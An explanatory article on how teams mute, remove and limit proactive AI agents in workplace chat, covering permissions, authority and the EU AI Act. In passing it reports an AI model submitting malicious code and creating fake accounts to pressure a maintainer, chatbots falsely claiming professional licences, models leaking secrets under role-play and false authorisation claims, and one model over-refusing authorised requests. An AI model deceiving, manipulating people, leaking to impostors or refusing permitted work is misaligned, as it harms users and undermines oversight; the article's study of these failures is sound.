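When an agent has no settings menu, people have to quiet it by talking to it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent named Lisa and managed it with remarks such as "Hold up, Lisa. You will come after I discuss, okay?" How firmly they managed it depended partly on how polite and helpful they found it. A polite agent may therefore get more speaking time than its ideas deserve.

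In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) tried giving people controls over Koala, an agent that took part in brainstorming sessions in Slack. In the first study, six groups of three IBM employees had three minutes per topic. They worked first without Koala, then with a version that replied only when someone addressed it, and finally with a version that also posted whenever it rated its own reply as valuable enough.

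Koala produced 73% of the ideas in the rounds it joined, and a third of the ideas the groups chose as their best. Nobody preferred to work without it, but 13 of the 18 participants preferred the version that waited for someone to address it. One participant compared the proactive version to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others". Another told it, "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?"

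The researchers then built a settings panel that any member could use at any time. It let people switch between the two versions, place replies in the channel or in threads, and shorten messages of more than 1,000 characters. It also had a relevance threshold. For each possible reply, the model estimates a value $v$ between 0 and 100, and Koala posts the reply only if

$$v \geq \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is 50, 75 or 90 for the settings "low", "medium" and "high".

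Nine months after the first study, 14 of the participants returned and rated the usefulness of the controls at 4.46 out of 5 on average. No group switched to the version that only answered when asked. The controls may not be what changed participants' minds, because the researchers had also given Koala a newer model and better instructions, and participants found it quieter and more relevant before they had seen the controls.

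Some settings didn't do what people expected. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, but then lost time looking through the threads. One participant assumed that a "high" threshold would make Koala talk more, when it makes Koala talk less. The presets in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) are easy to misread in the same way. The "non-stop chatter" preset has a stricter threshold (4.49) than the "selective participant" (4.09). It presumably talks more because of another setting, apparently the probability of a quick reply, which is 0.7 for the "non-stop chatter" and 0 for the "selective participant".

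Users would find a limit such as "two posts a day" easier to understand. But an agent that had spent its two posts on trivia would then have to keep quiet about the missing security review. The agent in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* avoids this by making minor points wait. A simple version of this idea would use a threshold that falls as the conversation continues:

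$$\theta(m) = \max(75,\ 100 - 2m),$$

where $m$ is the number of messages people have written since the agent's last post. A message with a value of 90 would have to wait for five human messages, one with a value of 80 for ten, and one with a value of 70 would never appear. The group could adjust the minimum of 75. This still relies on the model to judge its own replies, which Koala did poorly. Houde and colleagues had to add fixed rules, for example to keep it quiet when someone addressed another participant by name.

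An agent can also ask before it intervenes, though the question is itself a short interruption. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that users of its meeting agent preferred that it ask first rather than intervene fully autonomously.

Gumloop, which offers agents for Slack, is more cautious. According to *Why Does My Agent Respond to Every Message in a Slack Thread*, its agents by default reply in threads only when someone mentions them. Even if a user has changed this setting, an agent returns to mention-only mode once three or more people are talking in a thread. This prevents most false alarms, but an agent in a thread with five colleagues would never warn them of a problem without being asked.

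### Claude Tag's six ways to stop

Claude Tag, by contrast, may reply unasked by default. A member can change this for everyone by setting the channel to "Only when @-mentioned". Anthropic notes that Claude still follows threads it has already joined, so members have to quiet those one by one.

For people who want to go further, Anthropic lists six ways to stop Claude, "ordered from quietest to most complete". In the table, a bundle is a set of credentials and connections that lets Claude use other tools. A delegated administrator is someone whom an owner on the Enterprise plan has authorized to manage Claude Tag.

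| Step | Who may use it | What stops | What continues or remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask Claude to stay quiet in a thread | Members | Replies in that thread unless someone tags Claude | Replies elsewhere, routines, all stored data |
| 2. Remove Claude from the channel | Any member, unless the Slack administrator restricts the command | Reading and posting in the channel | Memory, transcripts and routines |
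| 3. Turn off the switch for a channel, a workspace or all channels | Owner or delegated administrator | Replies there, even if someone invites Claude back | All stored data; channels with their own switch on |
| 4. Remove the channel's scope | Owner | Routines; Anthropic also deletes the channel's memory, transcripts and published pages | Claude may keep answering with access inherited from the workspace |
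| 5. Delete a bundle | Owner or, in most cases, delegated administrator | Use of those credentials everywhere | Replies, memory, transcripts and routines; running sessions may keep a credential for a short time |
| 6. Uninstall the app | Slack administrator | Claude's presence in the workspace; Anthropic also deletes the workspace's data | Bundles, Claude's old posts in Slack, temporary backups |

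The order is misleading because Claude may still be able to talk after the fourth and fifth steps. Removing the scope makes Claude forget the channel but not necessarily leave it, and deleting a bundle removes its tools but doesn't stop it from talking. A group that wants Claude to leave and forget the channel has to remove it from the channel first, then ask an owner to remove the scope.

In July, neither removing a scope nor uninstalling the app deleted any data, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. That has also changed, so an administrator who learned the steps then could now delete a channel's memory by mistake.

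According to Anthropic's documentation from August, a channel's routines keep running after someone removes Claude, although they can't post there. A routine that updates a shared document every Monday could presumably continue after the group thinks the agent has gone. Anyone in the channel can disable a routine by asking Claude, so ordinary members should do this before removing the agent. Afterwards, they would probably need an owner's help.

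Removal also leaves a public channel open to Claude's search, which only an owner can limit to channels that Claude is in.

Any member can add Claude back, which restores its memory and routines. This helps if someone removed it in a bad mood, but it also lets one member reverse what the rest of the group decided. Only an administrator's switch prevents this. Even after an administrator uses it, routines and threads that Claude has already joined can continue in a channel shared across several of a company's workspaces.

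Microsoft's Channel Agent is much harder to bring back. According to Microsoft's *How to remove Channel Agent*, deleting it from its channel also removes it from every other conversation and deletes all its data. AdminDroid's *Explore Channel Agent in Microsoft Teams* explains that ordinary members can do this by default, unless the team's owner has stopped them from adding and removing apps. One member could therefore erase information that people in other chats rely on. Microsoft's *How to manage Channel Agent's settings* describes a milder option, removing the agent from individual conversations.

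### Who agreed to have an agent?

Keeping an agent out would be easier than removing it, but members often don't get to decide. Claude can automatically join new public channels whose names match a pattern set by an owner, such as names beginning with "inc-". A list of blocked patterns can keep it out of channels with "confidential" in their names, even if somebody invites it, except in some large organisations with several workspaces. Owners can also turn Claude off everywhere and then enable it in chosen channels. This last option comes closest to giving each group a say, provided the owner asks the group first.

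In Teams, a new team gets a Channel Agent along with its first channel, according to Microsoft's *How to create a Channel Agent for a Teams channel*. Facilitator's AI-generated notes are also on by default in chats, and Microsoft leaves it to administrators to turn them off, but in meetings a participant has to enable Facilitator.

Turning an agent off may not keep it off. In June 2026, Microsoft warned administrators who had turned off its apps for their whole organisation that some built-in agents would still become available unless they had configured those agents separately. A commenter on TonyRedmond's *Facilitator Agent Brings AI-Powered Notetaking to Teams Chat* (2025) reported turning Facilitator off in every session of a recurring meeting and having it come back each time. A single complaint doesn't show how common this was, or whether the cause was a fault or an overlooked setting.

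Team Agent's developers asked for much more consent. Besides the signed agreements and the list of people it could message privately, they provided a #NoAgent tag that anyone could add to a message, document or bug report to stop the agent from reading it. People could also change the agent's access to their files.

Yet the list didn't prevent the complaint that nobody on one team had agreed to private messages. Qadri and colleagues explain that the list only worked as intended if the team's administrator configured it properly and told people about it. They don't establish what went wrong in this team, but the administrator may have put everyone on the list, or people may have agreed without realising it. Either way, the system could have recorded a valid permission while the person receiving the messages felt that nobody had asked.

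An administrator can reliably choose which folders an agent may read, but can't know whether each colleague welcomes private comments on their tone. The agent could ask each person before sending the first comment, and treat silence as a refusal. This would take one short message per person, and everyone would know what they had agreed to.

Even if everyone signs, some may not want the agent. Another interviewee felt that Team Agent was "thrust upon us". If the agent can't join until everyone has signed, the last person to hold out keeps it from the whole team, and may sign to avoid an argument.

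The #NoAgent tag gives individuals some control without requiring anyone else's agreement, but they have to remember to add it every time, and colleagues can tell from the tag that a message is sensitive. The agent can also read the message's main point if someone repeats it in an untagged reply.

### One switch for five people

Individuals can mute an agent's private messages without a group decision. For example, a recipient of Claude's private suggestions can mute them for a week in all of the organisation's channels, while colleagues continue to receive theirs. A personal mute is less effective for posts to the whole group. If an engineer could hide one of the agent's posts from herself, her colleagues would still read it and might move a launch date because of it, and she wouldn't know why. The mute would spare her the distraction, but the agent could still influence her colleagues and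 read what she wrote.

The group therefore needs a shared setting, and someone has to control it. Everyone in the Koala study could change the settings, but a member independently decided to do so in only one of the six groups. This participant consulted the others first and still worried that the change was "very intrusive" for a colleague, who didn't mind.

Participants had different ideas about who should be able to change the agent's settings. One thought anyone could do it in a small, informal group but wanted an administrator to do it in a bigger channel. Another mentioned an office thermostat that only a few people may adjust. A third suggested putting each change to a majority vote, but a fourth pointed out that many people in large groups don't read every message and could miss the proposal.

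| Who decides | Effect on a lone objector | Effect on people who rely on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | Gets quiet at once, but may annoy colleagues | Can lose the agent because of one person |
| A majority | Is outvoted and may have to object openly | Keep the agent only if enough others want it |
| An administrator | Has to persuade one person, who may have introduced the agent | Have a stable setting, but may have no say in it |

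An individual veto works less well in larger groups. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of wanting the agent silenced. In a team of five, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$. In a channel of 50 it is $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$, so the agent would almost certainly be silent there even if nearly everyone liked it. Under a majority vote, an objector in the team of five would almost always lose, because the chance that at least three members want silence is only about 0.1%.

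According to Anthropic, one person can mute Claude Tag in a thread for everyone by selecting the thumbs-down button under one of Claude's replies. A notice explains that Claude is muted, but someone who only wanted to rate a bad answer may interrupt work that a colleague had asked for. Any member can bring Claude back by tagging it with a new request. This makes an accidental mute easy to undo, but it also lets any member override a deliberate one.

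For a small team, the fairest arrangement is probably to let any member pause the agent's unasked posts for a day, while letting everyone still tag it for help. The objector doesn't have to win a vote first, and a colleague who relies on the agent for summaries can still request them. The group does lose help it wouldn't have known to ask for, such as the warning about the security review. If someone wants a longer pause, the group can vote on it. The pause should continue until the vote is over, because otherwise the agent's supporters could end it by not voting.

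Letting any member pause the agent would not work in a channel with 1,500 members. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of pausing it on a given day, someone would do so on about 78% of days. An administrator could instead decide whether to pause it once a set number of members had asked, and publish the number of requests so that nobody could quietly ignore them.

A pause also doesn't help someone who objects to the agent reading their messages. Either the agent leaves, and those who rely on it lose it, or the objector has to put up with it or talk elsewhere. A second channel without the agent is a reasonable compromise, as long as the group doesn't make decisions there that the agent's users would miss.

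Guests have even less control. They can't mute or stop Claude, although by default it goes silent for everyone when a guest joins. If an administrator changes that setting, a guest who wants Claude silenced has to ask a member for help. Microsoft's *Allow users to delete bot messages in Teams*, by contrast, describes an option that lets anyone in a chat, including guests and anonymous users, delete a bot's messages if an administrator enables it. A guest can then remove a false statement, but also a correct warning that others haven't read yet.

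Administrators can make members' choices worse if they lock only some of the controls. When an owner blocks changes to a channel's Claude settings, members can no longer limit Claude to answering when tagged, but they can still use a command to remove it from the channel unless the Slack administrator has restricted that too. An engineer who only wants fewer interruptions then has to quiet Claude thread by thread, persuade an administrator, or remove Claude for all five colleagues. A company that wants to keep its agents in their channels should let members change the tag-only setting.

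## What authority may an agent have or claim in a group?

A group that keeps its agent can still limit the agent's authority. In the launch channel, someone has to decide which files the agent may open, whether it speaks as a helper or on behalf of the security team, and whom it obeys when the product manager and an engineer disagree. Limiting one of these does little to limit the others. Restricting an agent to reading the chat doesn't stop it from writing "Security requires a delay", and an agent that speaks only as a helper may still have access to the company's code.

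### Borrowed permissions

A personal assistant usually has the same permissions as its user. Slack's GitHub integration works the same way in a channel. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), it uses the GitHub account of whoever types the command and can access only what that person may see.

Nobody asked for message 40, so there is no requester whose permissions the agent could use. If it used the administrator's permissions, it could post things that only the administrator may read. If it used those of whoever spoke last, its access would change with every message. Anthropic adds that agents now respond to events long after the person who set the task has logged off.

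Claude Tag bases an agent's permissions on where in the workspace it is working. An administrator defines a baseline set of connections that every channel inherits, and can then change it for a single channel, for example by giving the engineers' channel access to the code. The same data warehouse can be read-only in a general channel and writable in the data team's private one. Each private channel has its own agent identity, while the public channels of a workspace share one.

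Software outside the model enforces these limits. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes a proxy that checks every request leaving Claude's workspace against the administrator's rules and attaches the password or key only at that point. The model never receives either, so nobody in the channel can get it to reveal them, though they can still get it to misuse the access it has.

Anthropic acknowledges that a member who has no access to a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's profile allows it. Borah calls this "authorization laundering" and points out that security teams have spent years containing the same fault in other software. For instance, a product manager could have the agent roll back a software release that she has no right to roll back herself. Tenable also sees an advantage, because people can't bring their own privileges into the channel through Claude,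 so any changes it makes are limited to places that an administrator chose.

Channel membership then controls who gets access. Tenable quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that access attached to a public channel goes "to anyone who joins that channel". In most Slack workspaces, any employee can join a public channel.

Tenable also reports that, for tools such as Google Drive, Claude reuses the login of the administrator or owner who connected the tool. If that person connected their everyday account, a shared channel could give access to their own documents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that, because no personal credentials are involved, "a shared channel can never become a side door into someone's private documents". A company can avoid the problem by creating a separate account for the agent.

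### Three rules for 100 files

Suppose the launch team's work is spread over 100 files. All five colleagues can open the 60 planning files. Only the three engineers can open the 30 code files, and only the product manager can open the ten supplier contracts. The fifth colleague, from marketing, can open only the plans. An administrator has given the agent access to the plans and the code, 90 files in all.

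Claude Tag currently lets the agent read any file that the channel's profile allows, no matter who asks. Slack's GitHub integration reads the files that the person asking may open. Anthropic plans to add a rule under which Claude acts only if both the channel and the person asking have permission.

| Rule | Files the agent reads for the product manager | For each engineer | For the marketer | Possible exposures |
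|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel permissions | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Requester's permissions | 70 | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Overlap of both | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

An exposure here means one person learning the contents of one file they can't open. The requester's rule allows the most exposures, even though it looks careful, because the agent replies in front of everybody. The engineers' questions could reveal 30 code files to two colleagues, and the product manager's questions could reveal ten contracts to four colleagues.

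The overlap rule stops the marketer from asking for the code, but she can still read the answer when an engineer asks. The rule therefore allows as many possible exposures as the present one, though an engineer now has to trigger each of them. Borah treats this as a separate risk and recommends that the agent check who will see a reply before posting it.

A rule that did so would limit public replies to the files that all five people can open:

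$$C \cap P_1 \cap P_2 \cap P_3 \cap P_4 \cap P_5.$$

That leaves the 60 plans and no exposures. It also suits a proactive group agent better than the planned overlap, which needs a requester and so cannot be applied to message 40. The drawback is that the least trusted member sets the limit for everyone. If a temporary colleague with access to only five files joined, the agent could use only those five when it spoke unasked. It could still use the code in a private reply to an engineer.

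Anthropic's June article announcing the planned overlap rule gives administrators conflicting advice. It suggests that they fit each channel's profile to its least-privileged member, which in the launch channel means removing access to the code. It also says that the teams who get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start and reduce it later. Administrators can follow both suggestions only in channels where every member has the same rights. In August, Borah noted that the overlap rule had not yet shipped.

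An agent's memory needs limits too. One Team Agent user told Qadri and colleagues that nothing the agent learned in a space of 20 people should suddenly reach a space of 1,500. Another wanted an agent that could follow the team leads' private chat and show "discretion" about it elsewhere. Claude Tag uses a fixed boundary. Anthropic says that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace.

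### Can the model guard a secret itself?

Administrators would be spared much of this work if models were discreet enough. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang and colleagues had 26 models guard confidential material such as a salary database. Each model had the list of authorised people, and users who weren't on it tried to get the information by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.

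Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly everyone who was entitled to an answer, but it leaked something in 36% of the conversations. Its privacy score fell from 98.6% in its first reply to 77.8% in its last. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but failed to serve 55% of the authorised requests properly. Among the newer models, GLM-5.3 came closest to doing well on both privacy (98.1%) and usefulness (92.9%). Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score still fell from 99.7% to 91.1% over ten rounds.

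Leaks also depended on who else was present, in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the person trying to trick it, but in none when legitimate users were there too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept secrets better when alone with that person. A team therefore can't assume that an agent that keeps secrets in private messages will also keep them in the team's channel. Until models get much better at this, an agent shouldn't hold information that some members of its channel must not learn.

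### Guests, and permission for one action

An administrator can leave Claude off while a guest is in the channel or choose a middle setting, "Channel only". In that setting, Claude works without the repositories, connections and instructions that the channel would otherwise inherit. According to Anthropic, a conversation that began before the guest arrived starts over with this narrower access when a member next writes in it.

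Access attached directly to the channel remains, and the guest can have Claude use it. In the example, a visiting contractor could reach all 90 files if the administrator attached them to the launch channel itself, but none if the channel inherited them from the workspace. The administrator may not have considered this difference when setting up the channel.

Guests can't approve anything; if one clicks "approve" on a request from Claude, nothing happens. But under the same setting, Claude can change the channel's notes when a guest asks it to. A contractor who can't approve a calendar change could presumably have Claude note that a supplier's parts need no security review, and that note might stop Claude from raising the issue for months. A sensible rule would require a member to confirm a guest's changes to the notes before they take effect.

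Anthropic plans approvals for members that cover one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. Some organisations already have a similar feature. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* explains that when a member asks for something that needs one of their own tools, Claude privately asks them for permission to use it. The member can allow it, allow it but check each result before it appears, or refuse.

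This would solve the problem of the ten contracts fairly well. The product manager could ask whether a delay triggers a penalty, let Claude open the contract through her account, and remove the price from the answer before her colleagues see it. While working on her request, Claude is designed to take direction only from her and to treat other people's posts as information.

A checkbox weakens the arrangement by letting her save her choice for future requests in every channel. If she ticks it after choosing "Allow", her approval of one action becomes a standing permission, although Claude still checks with her before posting anything that looks sensitive.

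Claude never uses these personal tools for work it starts on its own. That protects the product manager, but it also stops the agent from warning the group about a penalty clause nobody has thought of. The agent could ask her, "May I check the supplier contract for a penalty?" The request should go to somebody who already has access to the contract, even if an administrator has more power over the agent, because an administrator without that access would be approving something they can't judge.

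### Adviser, facilitator, devil's advocate or peer

An agent's standing is the weight its words are supposed to carry in the discussion. An adviser, which has the least standing, supplies facts or an opinion and leaves the decision to the group. People can ignore it without breaking any rule. One such agent looked up statistics for teams of baseball forecasters, who then picked more winners.

A facilitator claims some authority over how the group works, such as who speaks next and when to move on. In *Bot in the Bunch*, Kim, Eun and colleagues (2020) tested a chatbot that managed the time, encouraged quiet members and organised people's opinions. Groups with the bot appeared to voice more diverse opinions, and participation became more even in medium-sized groups, but the quality of their work didn't change. ChatGPT did worse in the consensus experiment by Gu and colleagues, where it kept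 asking for ideas after a group had agreed. A facilitator's mistake can use up the meeting, far longer than the minute it takes to correct a wrong fact from an adviser.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups a recommendation from one AI model and had a language model play devil's advocate, arguing against either the recommendation or the majority view. Arguing against the recommendation showed promise in helping groups rely on the first model when they should and not otherwise, and it didn't make the task feel like much more work.

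Research on people suggests a limit to the devil's advocate role. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that real disagreement in a group stimulated more and better ideas than role-played disagreement. An agent that objects on assignment may have the same weakness, since everyone knows it would have objected to the opposite plan too. It also has to state its role each time. If the launch agent argued for April as a devil's advocate and a latecomer took this for a real warning, the exercise alone could change the launch date.

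An agent that joins a group as a voting peer has the same formal power as everyone else. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), two people and an AI formed a committee to rank three English essays. A hidden researcher helped operate the AI, which could discuss and vote like the others. Participants valued its opinions, but it ended up in a secondary role because it couldn't keep up with the discussion or build on what people had said. The participants also disagreed about whether an AI should be their equal at all. Models follow conversations much better now, so keeping up may be less of a problem, but better models won't end the disagreement about equality.

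An equal vote can give an agent more influence than it appears to. In a committee of two people and an AI, the AI decides every yes-or-no question on which the people disagree. If four people are each equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of one another, they split two-two $6/16 = 37.5\%$ of the time, and an agent with the fifth vote would break every one of those ties. The agent would not have to live with the consequences, such as a late or failed launch.

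For most teams, adviser is the best default role for an agent. A warning such as message 40 carries weight because of the release checklist, and giving the agent a vote would not strengthen it. A group that wants a facilitator or a devil's advocate can ask the agent to take that role for a single meeting, which also makes it clear when the role ends.

### Should an agent push back?

Team Agent's users disagreed about whether it should correct them at all. One reported that people hated being "babysat" by an agent. Another would accept career feedback from senior colleagues but "would really really dislike that from any agent". One insisted that people should keep making the decisions because the company pays them to.

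Other users wanted a firmer agent. One compared it to a technical programme manager, whose job includes telling colleagues when they are talking nonsense, and didn't want the agent to be "really deferential". Another wanted it to chase collaborators about unfinished tasks.

The two camps overlap. The person who told Qadri and colleagues that some people don't like an agent telling them what to do had also welcomed its private warning about drifting work. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the agent comments on. Users were fairly open to pushback about tasks and plans, which they could check against a document. They objected most to comments on tone, mood and careers, where they had only the agent's judgement to go on. The sample is too small to prove the pattern, and the manager who could imagine welcoming such comments doesn't fit it. A team could still start by letting the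 agent challenge plans freely but comment on a person's conduct only if that person has asked it to.

### False credentials and invented supporters

Some agents claim authority that nobody gave them. The news site 404 Media reported in *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (2025) that chatbots made with Meta's tools claimed professional licences and invented licence numbers. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, then found that its own test chatbot did the same, even though the group had instructed the chatbot not to say it was licensed. Instructing an agent to be honest about its role is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

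In a workplace, an agent is more likely to falsely claim someone else's authority than to invent a credential of its own. "The security team has asked me to raise this" would carry more weight with the five colleagues than a reminder from a checklist, and the agent might write it even if the team hadn't asked, simply because such messages often begin that way. Whenever the agent says it speaks for someone, the software could require a link to the request and hold the message back if there is none. Jarvis already applies a similar rule to facts and stays silent unless it can point to a sentence in the document.

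A fixed name makes it a little harder to present an agent as having authority it lacks. Anthropic doesn't let customers change the Claude app's name or picture in Slack, so they can't rename it "Security Review", but Claude could still call itself that in a message.

An agent can also fake support from others. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted.

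An agent should have exactly one account in a workspace and no permission to create or invite others. Two extra accounts agreeing with the agent would stand out among five colleagues who know one another, but in a channel with 1,500 members they could pass for a growing consensus. This limit is easier to enforce than honesty because the workspace's software can block the creation of extra accounts, whatever the agent intends.

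### When colleagues give opposite orders

People also make false claims to agents, as the salary test shows, and even honest colleagues can give an agent conflicting instructions. In November, an engineer told the launch agent to check plans against the release checklist. If the product manager now tells it to stop mentioning the checklist, the agent has to decide whose instruction to follow.

Yang and colleagues tested how models handle such conflicts. Each simulated user had an authority level from 1 for an intern to 10 for the most senior executives, and the model had to choose which requests to accept. If $A$ is the set it accepted and $V$ the set it should have accepted, its score is

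$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}.$$

If a model should accept three requests but accepts only two of them and one it should have refused, it scores $4/6 \approx 67\%$. Disobeying the right person lowers the score, as does obeying the wrong one.

| Model | Score for choosing requests | Accuracy in carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 93.1% |
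| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% | 29.8% |

The best models choose well. GPT-5.2 scored far below its predecessor mainly because it was too restrictive, accepting only 46% of the requests that it could and should have accepted together. In a team, this would look more like repeatedly dropping tasks than defying authority.

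Models also carried out requests less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. The paper attributes this to the conflict, but its control tests support that explanation only for some models. When GPT-5.2 received only the top-ranking user's request in each conflict case, its accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 77.3% when it received everyone's requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse without the other users' requests. Only the two weaker models in this test improved, by about 6 and 11 points. The conflicting requests may simply have been harder to carry out.

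Writing the rules down more clearly didn't reliably help either. The researchers gave four models a verified list of who everyone was and how much authority they had, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's score rose 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell 5.8, and the changes in the other two were small enough to be chance.

Another test gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority came from owning the task. Three models followed this rule without trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on job titles. Such an agent might therefore follow a manager over the junior engineer who owns the release checklist.

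Yang and colleagues used a fixed seniority ranking so that their test would have a right answer, but they don't recommend that agents obey seniority. They warn that building seniority alone into an agent could reinforce existing imbalances of power. Authority should instead come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on ownership, delegation and consent.

In the launch channel, such a policy could have three rules. The product manager decides the date. The engineer who owns the checklist decides what is on it and whether the agent checks plans against it. Each person decides whether the agent may message them privately. The product manager therefore can't use her rank to stop the reminder, but she can still choose March.

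Claude Tag has few ways to enforce a policy like this. On the Enterprise plan, a company can restrict who may use Claude by role, and messages from excluded members then reach Claude only as background. But the restriction covers the whole workspace, and Anthropic says it can't be narrowed to a list of people for one channel. The three lines would have to go into the channel's instructions, and they would work only if the model followed them.

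For a single job, the group can avoid the problem by appointing one person to direct the agent. Yang and colleagues had models schedule meetings, first with every participant speaking for themselves and then with one organiser who answered from everyone's calendar. Using an organiser raised the success rate by 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. When participants' availability was known from the start, having an organiser raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 63% to 94%. A real organiser wouldn't have everyone's constraints to hand, and the work of asking colleagues about their week would offset part of that gain.

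### Earned autonomy

A new agent has no record with the group, so the group can't know how much authority it deserves. Several of Team Agent's users thought it had started with too much. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. Some teams had arranged this themselves, including one that gave the agent only low-stakes work in the team's internal chat, where colleagues could correct it.

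Qadri and colleagues recommend that an agent start with tight limits on what it does unasked, and that the team loosen them as it proves competent. They don't specify the steps. For the launch channel, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do unasked | Moves up when | Moves down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Nothing | The group is happy with its answers for a month and agrees to go on | It is already at the bottom |
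| Rehearsing | Save the messages it would have posted, for members to rate each week | Members would have wanted 59 in a row | Members no longer find the ratings worth their time |
| Posting | Post in the channel, at most twice a day | 59 posts in a row draw no justified objection | Two justified objections in a month |
| Acting | Make changes that it announces an hour ahead and that anyone can undo | There is no higher stage | One justified objection |

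At any stage, an agent that made a false claim about its role or tried to get around its permissions would go back to answering only when asked. A person would have to approve each irreversible action, however good the agent's record.

The rehearsal matters because an agent's skill at answering questions is little evidence that it will know when to speak. It takes some of the group's time but doesn't interrupt anyone. At 20 seconds per message, one member could rate 59 messages in about 20 minutes.

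The number 59 comes from the same calculation as the sample of 300 logged silences. An agent that went wrong in 5% of its interventions would have only a $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$ chance of making 59 in a row without an error. At two posts a day, 59 posts take about six weeks. Even an agent with an error rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time, so a patient group might allow one error. Ruling out an error rate of 1% in the same way would take 299 posts without an error, or about seven months. Track records can't show that an agent is safe enough for actions where one mistake in a hundred would be a disaster.

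Anthropic similarly advises administrators to start with a basic profile in a few channels, read the records, and then extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". A team new to the agent should prefer this to granting broad access from the start.

A serious objection to this scheme is that an agent's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A new colleague who handles three difficult bugs well probably also knows not to tag the vice-president in sixteen bugs. Team Agent could find an obscure bug and still leave false corrections throughout a team's documents. One user pointed out that people don't usually combine such extremes. The ordinary way of judging a colleague therefore fails for an agent, because success at one task could earn it freedom in another that it does very badly.

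The model tests add to the worry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked almost perfectly discreet in its first replies but much less discreet by the end of the same conversations. A team that had built up a record with GPT-5.1 and then received GPT-5.2 would have seen its agent drop more than half of the requests it should have kept.

Part of the answer is to keep a separate record for each kind of intervention, so that an agent that gives good reminders about the checklist may give more of them but gains no right to comment on anyone's tone. If its model changes, the agent should go back to rehearsing. But five kinds of intervention with 59 trials each require 295 trials, which at two a day again takes about seven months, longer than many projects last. The agent's accuracy can also vary within a single kind. The launch agent might be right about every review that people book through the calendar and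 wrong about every review they arrange by phone.

Earned autonomy therefore works best for frequent interventions that do little harm when they go wrong, such as short reminders in the channel. A group can collect evidence from these quickly and tolerate the errors it finds. The 30 files of code and the ten contracts need fixed limits from the first day, because the agent's first mistake with them could do serious harm.

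## What do laws and official frameworks require?

Nearly all the rules that bind a proactive group agent were written for other technologies, such as customer-service chatbots, software that ranks job applicants, or hidden microphones. If the five colleagues in the launch channel work in Dublin, the European Union's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, apply to their agent. If they work in San Francisco, the main rules concern recorded conversations and bots that deceive consumers.

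### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of Claude Tag is Anthropic, not the employer who installs it. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is also a provider.

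According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, both consumers and professionals must be told that they are dealing with an AI from the start of the first interaction. Providers may leave out the notice only if the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, but it may well cover the launch team. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, explains in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* that internal assistants generally need no extra notice if the staff who use them have suitable training and clearly understand that the assistants are AI. A contractor who joins the channel for two weeks has had no such training, so a provider shouldn't rely on the exception wherever guests can join.

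AKOS also lists notices that are too vague, including "I am a digital assistant" and a line in the terms of use. By that standard Slack's "APP" badge looks doubtful, since it shows a guest that software posted the message but not that an AI wrote it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines also call for an autonomous agent to disclose whom it acts for, and to repeat this at key steps. Nobody requested message 40, so the agent would presumably have to name the employer as the party it acted for.

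Article 50 applies only when the AI itself communicates with a person. If an agent reads a guest's messages for a month without replying, the provider probably owes the guest no notice. The European Commission also excludes communication through a human intermediary, so if the agent privately suggests that an engineer raise her doubts about March, and she does, nobody has to tell the other four where the idea came from.

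The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. For systems that were on the market before 2 August, this duty began on 2 December 2026. The mark is of little use to the colleagues, because they can't see it without special software. The Commission also allows a narrow exemption for some business uses.

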